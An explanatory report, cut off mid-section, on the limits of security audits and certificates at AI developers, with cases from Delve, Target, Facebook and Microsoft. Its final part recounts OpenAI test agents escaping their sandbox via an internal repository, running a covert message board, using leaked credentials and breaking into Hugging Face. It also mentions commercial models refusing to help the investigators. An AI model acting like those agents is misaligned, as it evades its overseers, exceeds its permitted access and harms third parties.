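According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's 2026 SOC 2 Type 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. The previous report covered January 1 to June 30, 2025, so there is no gap between them. The newer report provides no evidence about anything later, including the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026. Companies often cover the time since their last report with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

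OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, lists eight enterprise products within the scope of its audit programmes: the API Platform, the coding assistant Codex, Presence (a platform for voice and chat agents), and the Business, Enterprise, Education, Healthcare and Teachers versions of ChatGPT. Two government versions, one of ChatGPT and one of the API, have FedRAMP Low and Moderate status. OpenAI lists no research or training environment and no consumer version of ChatGPT.

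The audit may still have tested some controls relevant to weights, because the API needs a copy of the weights on the servers that run it. OpenAI may also use one login system for both product engineers and researchers. But a customer can't infer from a tick next to "API Platform" that anyone tested the computers on which OpenAI trains its models or lets agents practise hacking.

The system description in the SOC 2 report would help settle this, because it should explain which infrastructure the audit covered. OpenAI restricts the report to authenticated users of the portal. Salesforce, which passes the report on to its own customers, treats it as confidential in the terms on its page *SOC 2 Report*. Anyone without access cannot check the system description, the exceptions, or whether the opinion was qualified. The anonymous tracking site StackPosture, on its page *OpenAI*, also lists a public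 SOC 3 report, a shorter version for general readers that leaves out the individual tests and results.

OpenAI's SOC 2 attestation covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It leaves out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. This omission is common and matters little for theft. The portal also lists ISO/IEC 27001 certification and three related standards for cloud security and privacy. The announcement of the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate names the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, while the July list includes more products. The scope has presumably grown, so a careful customer would ask for the current certificate and the statement of applicability, which the portal lists among its documents.

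General statements about security also need to be compared with the scope of the certificates. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI tells business customers that independent third parties regularly audit its infrastructure, including through simulated attacks. "Infrastructure" could mean every computer OpenAI runs or only those behind its products, and the certificates support the narrower reading. The simulated attacks might well be better evidence than a SOC 2 report of how OpenAI's security would withstand determined attackers, but OpenAI doesn't give their scope or results on that page.

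An incident during the 2026 audit period illustrates how hard it is to judge operating effectiveness from outside. OpenAI's API keeps an audit log that customers can use to review activity in their accounts. According to an incident report on OpenAI's status page, engineers split one large service into several smaller ones in November 2025 and set a variable incorrectly in one of them. Log events from that service then disappeared. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from customers and opened an incident on February 19, 2026.

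The log was therefore incomplete for at least about 80 days. If an auditor had picked 25 days of the year at random and looked for these events, the chance of missing the gap would have been about 0.2 per cent. Sampling works well on a failure that lasts this long, but only if the test checks for the affected events. An auditor who only confirmed that logging was switched on, or who sampled events from a service that still worked, would have found nothing wrong. The public can't tell whether the SOC 2 report lists the failure as an exception or whether the auditor never tested that log.

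Other developers publish much the same kinds of evidence. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and its online trust centre also lists SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 for its commercial services. The French developer Mistral lists SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 too. Google has its AI services for businesses certified largely as part of Google Cloud. It publishes a SOC 3 report and ISO certificates, but shares its SOC 2 reports only with customers. Its ISO certificates name products and locations, which gives the public more detail on scope than the other two companies provide. All three companies' evidence mainly addresses whether customers' data is safe in the services they buy. None of these certificates tests a claim such as Anthropic's ASL-3, which concerns theft of the model itself.

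### The allegations against Delve

The auditors described so far were competent and honest, though somewhat short of time. In March 2026, an anonymous author writing as DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that hundreds of companies had received SOC 2 reports without a real audit. The allegation was against Delve, a startup founded in 2023 that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and HIPAA. DeepDelver claimed to work for one of Delve's customers.

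In December 2025 an anonymous email had told Delve's customers that anyone could open a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports. DeepDelver and employees of other customers collected the drafts and compared the text. Of 575 files, 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were forms for ISO/IEC 27001. They found the following:

- One oddly worded sentence about endpoint security was in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. It was in the system description, the part that should be particular to each company.
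- All 259 Type 2 reports had the same test procedures and conclusions. In every one, the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from the sentence.
- All 259 also recorded no significant changes to key staff and no departing customers during the audit period.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, although the customer had not yet supplied a description of its system.

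The matching results are harder to explain innocently than the matching descriptions. If 99 per cent of startups go through an audit period without a significant change in key staff, which seems generous, the chance that 259 independent companies all do so is about 7 per cent. If the share is 90 per cent, the chance is about one in 700 billion. Somebody almost certainly copied the conclusion from a template.

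Delve rejected the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it provides software and draft reports, while independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It argued that companies working to the same standards will naturally have similar reports, and that the auditors supply the templates it uses. It also denied producing fake evidence. DeepDelver had described ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, but Delve called such documents starting points for customers to edit.

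This defence is reasonable for the shared wording of controls but weaker for shared test results, because an auditor can't know before testing that a company had no incidents. The leaked files were drafts, so the final reports could still be sound if the auditors later did their own tests and corrected the results. DeepDelver alleged that they did not, and that audit firms signed the template more or less as it stood. The best evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which record what they tested, but these aren't public. DeepDelver identified the audit firm Accorp as Delve's preferred partner, but according to Development Corporate, Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve.

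*Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, by Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later took a more apologetic tone, saying that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Kaushik wrote that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had stopped any automation that touched the auditors' work. He offered customers free new audits and penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in. He also maintained that the evidence came from a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, and that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots. Stolen files could still be genuine, so the claim of an attack doesn't resolve the allegations about the reports.

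Some of Delve's business partners and customers didn't wait for an answer. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university news site, cites a TechCrunch report of April 4 that Delve and the startup investor Y Combinator had "parted ways". LiteLLM, an AI software project, had obtained two certifications through Delve before malware infected it in March. On March 30 it announced that it would recertify with Vanta, a competitor of Delve.

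DeepDelver's account of its own employer may be the most useful part for anyone who relies on these reports. The company bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test included. It had no time to rewrite policies that it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway, and it kept quiet when customers' questionnaires received false answers. By DeepDelver's account, many large customers never opened the report. The company wanted a report quickly and many customers only wanted to know that there was one, so neither had much reason to pay for a thorough audit.

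### How accountants check one another

No one knows how common unsound reports are. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article for companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, says the alleged practices are probably unusual but that there is no way to tell. Most of the examples DeepDelver names are startups such as Lovable and Cluely, rather than frontier AI developers.

The accounting profession has found related problems. CPA firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. In the Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA warns that some firms rely too heavily on compliance platforms and produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. In AICPA's view, such audits don't meet professional standards. The article doesn't accuse Delve of this.

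A reviewer may not notice that a report is copied without comparing it with another from the same firm. In May 2026, AICPA told reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short audits, they may now select several files, often about five, and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work.

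In the press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), the chief growth officer of RISCPoint, a compliance firm, claims that a growing number of audit firms own shares in the platforms that build their clients' controls. An auditor in that position would profit from the product it was judging. The claim needs better evidence, because RISCPoint sells competing services and names no firms, but customers still have reason to ask whether their auditor has a stake in the platform they use.

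Customers can also look up an AI developer's auditor in AICPA peer review records, using the auditor's name from the SOC 2 report. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Marc Rubbinaccio (2026) of Secureframe, which sells compliance software, identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 audits among 24,041 such records.

Peer review has the same sampling problem as the audits. A reviewer who compares five of a firm's reports will very probably notice if the firm copies its test results in every engagement. But if the firm does inadequate work for only one client in ten, a random sample of five reports has a 59 per cent chance of including none from those clients.

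## Breaches at organisations that had passed audits

A customer can ignore an audit report once they find out that the auditor copied it from a template. A serious breach at an organisation that passed an apparently genuine audit is harder to interpret. The auditor may have been wrong about the controls, the controls may have lapsed after the audit, or the audit may not have covered the part that failed. The remedy depends on which happened, since more frequent audits do little good if they examine the wrong systems.

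### Payment cards: Heartland and Target

Card companies require businesses that handle card data to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor in New Jersey, disclosed a very large breach in January 2009. SC Media reported that Heartland had been validated as compliant at the time of the breach. Visa then removed Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies. According to Computerworld, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, said that the breach would not have happened if Heartland had been vigilant about staying compliant. On Visa's account, the audit was correct when it was done, but Heartland later fell out of compliance.

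The breach at Target, an American retail chain, is better documented. Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, testified in March 2014 that Target's systems were certified as compliant in September 2013, after meeting about 300 requirements. Intruders got in about two months later, on November 12, and took data on about 40 million payment cards and personal details of up to 70 million people. His testimony is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015).

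The committee's staff pieced the attack together from press reports and expert analyses, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). It apparently went like this:

1. The attackers stole a login from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and paperwork.
2. They moved from there to the part of the network that ran the tills. Public reports don't make clear how.
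3. They installed malware on the tills, which copied card data from memory before Target encrypted it.
4. On November 30 they began installing software to move the data out. Target's intrusion detection system raised urgent alerts, but the security team did not react. It had also not allowed the system to delete malware automatically.
5. The data started leaving on December 2. Target learned of the breach ten days later, when the Justice Department called.

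A PCI DSS assessor might have applied the standard correctly and still missed the weak login. The standard required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks. But the contractor's login was for a billing system, which the staff noted was not technically part of the payment system. If the two systems were poorly separated, the assessor should arguably have treated the billing system as in scope, in which case the audit was wrong. The staff could not settle the point because Target had not finished its own forensic examination when they wrote.

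Target also ignored alerts. Mulligan said that the company logged more than a billion events a day, which its software narrowed to a few hundred for staff to review. The alerts worked, and an assessor in September could have confirmed that, but no assessor could have known that an analyst would misjudge one of them in November. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*, Target had reported costs of $248 million by the time it was published.

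### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order settling charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to audit its privacy controls every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the two years to February 2017 and concluded that the controls had operated effectively throughout.

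In December 2015, in the middle of that period, Facebook learned from press reports that an academic had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. He had collected the data through a personality quiz app, without needing to break into any system. Facebook's rules at the time let apps gather data about the friends of people who installed them, so a few hundred thousand installations exposed the data of up to 87 million people, by Facebook's later estimate.

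The assessment seems to have focused mostly on other matters. PricewaterhouseCoopers tested controls that Facebook had designed and described, and most of the data had left Facebook before the two-year assessment period began. The finding that controls worked throughout that period is harder to excuse, because Facebook knew of the misuse and had relied largely on the recipients' word that they had deleted the data. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, and its new order forbids assessors to rely mainly on what Facebook's management tells them. With that rule, the FTC admitted fairly directly that the earlier assessments had allowed too much reliance on management's word.

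### The stolen Microsoft key

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is probably the most thorough public investigation of a breach at a heavily audited company. The United States government set up the Board in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, modelling it on the agency that investigates air crashes. Eight federal officials and four people from outside government took part in the review. They gathered briefings and documents from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, victims of the intrusion, intelligence agencies, security firms and competing cloud providers.

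Participation was voluntary, and in the Board's view Microsoft cooperated fully. It answered questions from November 2023 onwards. The Board did not run its own forensic examination of Microsoft's systems, so on many points it depended on what Microsoft had found and chose to tell it. It could compare Microsoft's account with those of the victims and government investigators, and ask other cloud providers whether they would have stopped the same attack.

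The attack relied on forged tokens. When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider's identity system issues a temporary token signed with a secret key. The mail service then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone with the key can forge tokens for any account the key covers.

Storm-0558, a hacking group that the Board linked to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked signatures made it work for business and government mailboxes too. The group could therefore open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. In May and June 2023, it got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.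 The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable. Any of several controls would have stopped or limited it:

- Retiring old keys. Microsoft had meant to retire this one in March 2021. It changed its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no alert to tell anyone that an old key was still active.
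- Separating consumer and business accounts. Without the signature flaw, the group could not have reached the State Department's mail with this key.
- Recognising forged tokens. Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject one that it never issued. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that Microsoft had not made.
- Limiting what one key can open. Oracle's cloud service gives each customer a separate key pair. Microsoft had a single key that signed tokens for all consumers.

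Companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies can't leave inconvenient controls out of a FedRAMP assessment, but the government's requirements may omit them in the first place. The Board found that compliance requirements for government cybersecurity did not consistently demand sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. An assessor could have checked every requirement correctly and had no reason to ask why a seven-year-old key still worked. So these audits at least partly missed the practices that mattered in this breach, and checking the same requirements more carefully would not have fixed that.

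The Board recommended adding such practices to the government's catalogue of controls, re-examining old FedRAMP authorisations, and allowing special reviews after very serious incidents. It also wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to check each year which of the practices the major cloud providers had adopted, and to publish the results, including any company's refusal to answer.

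### The customer who noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On June 15, 2023, the department's security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day an alert rule they had written themselves, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times.

The rule used a log that recorded each time someone opened items in a mailbox. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers with a premium licence, which the State Department had bought and few, if any, of the other victims had. The rule also depended on three years of work by State's staff to learn which programs normally opened its mailboxes, so that it could pick out an unfamiliar one. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but staff investigated anyway.

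The Commerce Department, another victim, had no premium licence. Microsoft told the department on June 23 that the group had taken its data on June 21, but logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on June 6. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce after the attack, but could not supply records it had not collected before then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same trouble checking Microsoft's statements about the British victims.

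CISA recreated most of the attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log. Customers who paid for that log therefore had access to the evidence needed to catch the attack, but an ordinary compliance audit of Microsoft would not have shown which customers had decided not to buy it. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers supply such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

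### The cause that nobody could establish

Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key while Microsoft was creating it. For each hypothesis, teams tried to work out how the theft could have happened and to prove that it could not happen again and that Microsoft would now detect it. This work was still going on nine months later.

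In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the key had ended up in the crash dump, a file recording what was in the computer's memory. Staff had moved the file to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 could have reached it through an engineer's account that it had compromised in 2021. The engineer had come from a company that Microsoft had bought, and had brought a device that the group had already broken into.

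Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had called the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because for six months customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

The Board could conclude that the intrusion was preventable without knowing how the group got the key, because a retired key would have been useless however the group obtained it. But without knowing how the key was taken, nobody outside the group can say whether the route it used is closed or whether it took other keys. Microsoft has said it is confident that the group only got into email, based on its own analysis of its logs and its tracking of the group.

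The theft of a model's weights could leave investigators in much the same position. Microsoft's original key stayed in place, and the company learned of the copy only because the thief used it against a customer that was monitoring for intrusions. Someone who stole model weights could run them on private computers, where the developer would have no chance to detect their use.

### What became of the Board

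On January 20, 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees, including the Board. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that had hacked nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

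On May 30, Senator Warner's office (2025) published a letter in which senators asked the department to re-establish the Board. All four signatories were Democrats, according to MeriTalk. The department does not appear to have appointed new members since, so an intrusion like the one at Microsoft would probably not receive a public investigation of this kind now.

### Why breached companies are the wrong sample

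The Heartland, Target, Facebook and Microsoft cases can't establish that audits are ineffective, because investigators rarely study the audited companies that had no breach.

To judge whether audits prevent breaches, one has to count the companies that were not breached as well as those that were. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies pass an audit, and that passing halves the yearly chance of a breach from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. In an average year, 18 of the companies that passed and four of the others would suffer a breach. Someone who studied only those 22 companies, and not the 978 without a breach, would find that 82 per cent had passed an audit and might wrongly conclude that audits are worthless.

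The Cyber Safety Review Board partly avoided this problem by interviewing other cloud providers. It could then report that Microsoft lacked controls its competitors had, which is much more informative than a list of Microsoft's faults. But it compared only a handful of companies, relying mostly on their own descriptions, and a competitor with no known breach may have been breached without noticing.

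### Judging compliance after the breach

The card industry has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of sample. In March 2009, after the Heartland breach, Richey said that no breached organisation had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach (CU Times, 2009). She made essentially the same claim in 2014, at the hearing where Target described its certificate.

Both statements can be true because, as Visa pointed out in 2009, validation happens once a year while compliance is a continuing effort. The Finextra blog post *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called this distinction "a clever get-out", and it does create a problem for customers. In October 2013 a customer could have learned that Target had passed its audit, but not whether it would still comply on November 12.

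How much the claim proves depends on how often companies without a breach are fully compliant. If a standard has 300 requirements and a typical company meets each one 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 5 per cent of companies are fully compliant on any given day (0.99 to the power 300). Investigators who examined 20 breached companies would then have a 37 per cent chance of finding none fully compliant, even if compliance had no effect on breaches.

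If companies instead met each requirement 99.9 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent would be fully compliant on a given day. It would then be practically impossible for 20 breached companies all to be non-compliant by chance, and Visa's claim would be very strong evidence for the standard. Without knowing what share of companies that had no breach were fully compliant, we can't tell whether the claim is very weak evidence or nearly conclusive.

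Hindsight makes it harder to compare audits with breach investigations. An investigator who knows how the intruder got in will examine that route closely, and will often judge a control inadequate because it failed. An assessor who visited before the breach had 300 requirements to check and didn't know which one would matter. A fair comparison would require equally determined investigators to make unannounced visits to companies where nothing had gone wrong.

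Financial incentives may also affect whether a breached company is judged to have been compliant. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, Visa can impose penalties on a merchant's bank for non-compliance, and may waive them if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. The breached company and its bank therefore have a reason to argue that the company was compliant, while the card network has an interest in defending its standard. The investigators may still be right, but their findings are not neutral measurements.

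A whistleblower sued Kettering Health System in Ohio, claiming that its statements to the government about its use of electronic records were false because patient records had been breached. An American appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, as McNeil reported in *EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation* (2016). On this view, an organisation can meet its obligations and still suffer a breach, whereas Visa said it had yet to encounter such a case.

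### Studies that compare hospitals

A better test is to compare organisations that passed audits with similar ones that did not. Most of the research concerns American hospitals, largely because they have to report breaches. The federal "meaningful use" programme paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested that they met certain standards, including some for protecting patient data. Because hospitals vouched for themselves, this is a weaker check than an outside audit.

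*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) examined whether attestation changed the number of breaches. It matched hospitals that attested with hospitals that had seemed about equally likely to attest but did not, then compared how breaches changed over time in the two groups. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups and of any trend that affects both equally. For example, if breaches fell by three per hundred hospitals in the attesting group and by one per hundred in the other, the estimated effect of attestation would be a fall of two per hundred.

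The results depended on the type of breach:

| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Internal and accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious | No link | No link |

Accidents may have risen early on because staff made more mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or because the hospitals became better at noticing mistakes they had always made. If detection did improve, external breaches may have fallen by more than the measured amount, because the attesting hospitals would also have caught a larger share of them.

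Angst, Block, D'Arcy and colleagues studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013 in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). The researchers used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups. They interpreted one as substantive adopters, which build security into their work, and the other as symbolic adopters, which buy it mainly to look respectable. Security investments did less to prevent breaches at the symbolic adopters, and having more security technology did not reduce breaches by itself.

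This fits DeepDelver's account of a company that adopted policies it knew were inaccurate to get a report. But the researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from traits such as size, age and ownership, without observing how staff used the technology. The labels may therefore partly reflect something else, such as a lack of money.

Fox School of Business' *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* describes a study by Sunil Wattal and colleagues of more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015. Hospitals that joined a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records, became 35 per cent less likely to suffer a breach and adopted more security software. Joining an exchange is not an audit, so the figure doesn't apply to audits. But the study does suggest that an outside commitment can improve security when it leads an organisation to change what it does.

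Evidence of this quality is scarce for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports. Insurers are well placed to provide it, because they know whether each customer held a certificate and whether it made a claim. However, claims data leave out breaches that caused no loss or that the customer didn't notice.

### Size, reporting and detection

Three differences between audited and unaudited organisations can distort any such comparison.

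Size is the most obvious confounding factor. Large organisations are more likely to buy audits, and they also have more computers, staff and data worth stealing. A simple comparison could therefore show more breaches among audited companies even if every audit helped. Researchers can match organisations by size, but it is harder to match them by how attractive they are to attackers.

Reporting duties also vary. A hospital has to report a large breach of patient data to the government, while a software company that loses its source code may not have to tell anyone. *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches* (Kim and Kwon, 2019) used data from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which compiles breaches that have become public. Any study that relies on such records counts only known breaches. If audited companies are mostly in industries with strict reporting laws, they will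 look less secure than they are.

Better detection can even reverse the apparent effect of an audit. Here is a hypothetical example with 100 organisations in each group:

| | Not audited | Audited |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that occur | 10 | 6 |
| Share that the organisation detects | 40% | 80% |
| Breaches that researchers can count | 4 | 4.8 |

The audits prevented 40 per cent of breaches, yet the audited group has 20 per cent more breaches on record than the unaudited group. This problem is smaller for payment card breaches, because thieves use or sell the stolen numbers and banks notice the fraud. A company can therefore learn of its own breach from outsiders, as Target did.

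Organisations that choose an audit may also care more about security already, and so would have had fewer breaches even without it. Matching cannot fully remove this difference. A certificate can still help a customer find a careful supplier, whether or not the audit made the supplier careful. The difference matters much more to a government deciding whether to require audits, because careless companies would then obtain certificates too.

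### What passing an audit predicts

The best-supported estimate is that organisations that pass an audit have modestly fewer external breaches, mainly in the first year afterwards. This estimate comes mainly from Kwon and Johnson's study of hospitals that attested to their own compliance. An outside audit might reduce breaches more, but a company that wants only the certificate could easily see a smaller reduction. The evidence does not support a percentage estimate of the reduction for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, and it gives no reason to expect fewer malicious acts by insiders.

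There are too few frontier AI developers to estimate from their data alone how much audits reduce breaches. Suppose that 2 per cent of unaudited companies suffer a breach each year and that audits cut this by 35 per cent, the size of the effect that Wattal and colleagues found for information exchanges. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 5,200 company-years of data from audited companies and the same amount from unaudited ones. Ten developers would take more than 500 years to produce enough data for just one of these groups.

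A customer can therefore reasonably think a developer is somewhat less likely to suffer an ordinary criminal break-in if it has passed a recent audit of the relevant systems. But the audit should barely change anyone's estimate of whether a state could steal the model weights or an agent could escape its sandbox, because none of these studies measured anything like those risks.

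## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. This is probably the best-documented security incident at a frontier AI developer so far, because Hugging Face had logs, OpenAI had transcripts, and the agents left a good deal of evidence on public websites. OpenAI also let outside researchers study part of what happened.

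The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from an internal repository that OpenAI hosted with a program called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), this repository became the agents' main way out of the sandboxes.

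Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's internal tests contain 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Most of the agents that caused the trouble could not succeed honestly and had the time and computing budget to keep trying.

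### From the first warning to the disclosure

Almost everything known about the weeks before the attack comes from OpenAI's report. The main events were these, with dates in Coordinated Universal Time:

- May 12. During a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the repository asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the repository became an improvised message board.
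- May 26. Agents exploited a flaw in the repository to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.
- June 26. Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the repository.
- June 27. A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
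- July 4 to 7. The agents' traffic crashed the repository. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests.
- July 8. Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- July 10. An agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others.
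- July 11 to 13. Agents made a Hugging Face server disclose internal credentials, ran their own commands on 41 servers, spread into several clusters of computers, and copied private data and four private code repositories.
- July 16. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which AI model was behind it.
- July 17. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
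- July 19. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.
- July 20. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruders. It told the public the next day.

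OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, because someone at the company noticed part of the problem in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Responders identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that in early July the board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. More alerts would not have helped much if the people who received them saw no reason to stop the test or tell anyone senior.

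Agents found another flaw and were back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt repository online. An auditor who visited on July 7 could have confirmed that OpenAI had investigated the compromise, replaced the affected system and blocked the vulnerable routes, but those findings would have been a poor guide to what the agents could do on July 8.

Other agents set off the July 19 alert by attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. By then, more than eight days had passed since agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17, it could have said in good faith that it knew of no attack by its agents on anyone. Without the July 19 alert, it might have remained unaware of any attack for some time.

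### Who investigated, and with what access

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first published account of the attack, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached partner or customer data.

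Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses AI to sort security alerts. It also wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. An outside investigator of an AI incident could meet the same refusals. This would be awkward if only the company under investigation could lift the restriction.

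On July 28 Hugging Face released a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) called extremely detailed. According to the passage from it quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. They found these in the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox, then matched them with the logs of Hugging Face's own servers.

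Hugging Face was better placed than most victims because it could see some of what the agents did before they reached its systems. This was possible because they had worked partly from a computer outside OpenAI. Hugging Face could not see the agents' written reasoning or anything they did inside OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's account ran to 23 printed pages, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post on the incident at about the same time.

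OpenAI had far more to work with, including its internal logs, the models themselves and the staff who had handled the alerts. In August it told the Black Hat security conference that it was using AI to help review more than 7 billion logs, according to SC Media. It published its main report on August 26. OpenAI also had the most to lose from the findings, so outside checks on its account are important.

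The main outside check came the same day from METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why, based on records that OpenAI supplied.

The last of the four groups had no access to either company and worked from public information. Engineers at the startup Parse, with researchers from Palisade Research and other organisations, published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* on September 25. DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* explains that Parse at first suspected the agents had used its service. They had not, but while searching public links, Parse's engineers found nearly a million shortened web addresses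 in which the agents had stored pieces of data and code.

| Account | Access | Dates covered | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 and 28 | Its own logs, and the agents' logs from an outside sandbox | July 9 to 13 | How the victim detected the intrusion and what the intruders did on its systems |
| OpenAI, August 26 | Its own logs, transcripts, models and staff | April 20 to July 20, with later repairs | The early warnings, the staff's decisions and the attack on OpenAI itself |
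| Wijk and colleagues, August 26 | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and talks with nine OpenAI researchers | June 26 to July 13, mostly from July 7 | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and what reasons they gave |
| Swarm traces, September 25 | Public traces only | July 9 to 13 for the links | Activity that neither company had described in public |

### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

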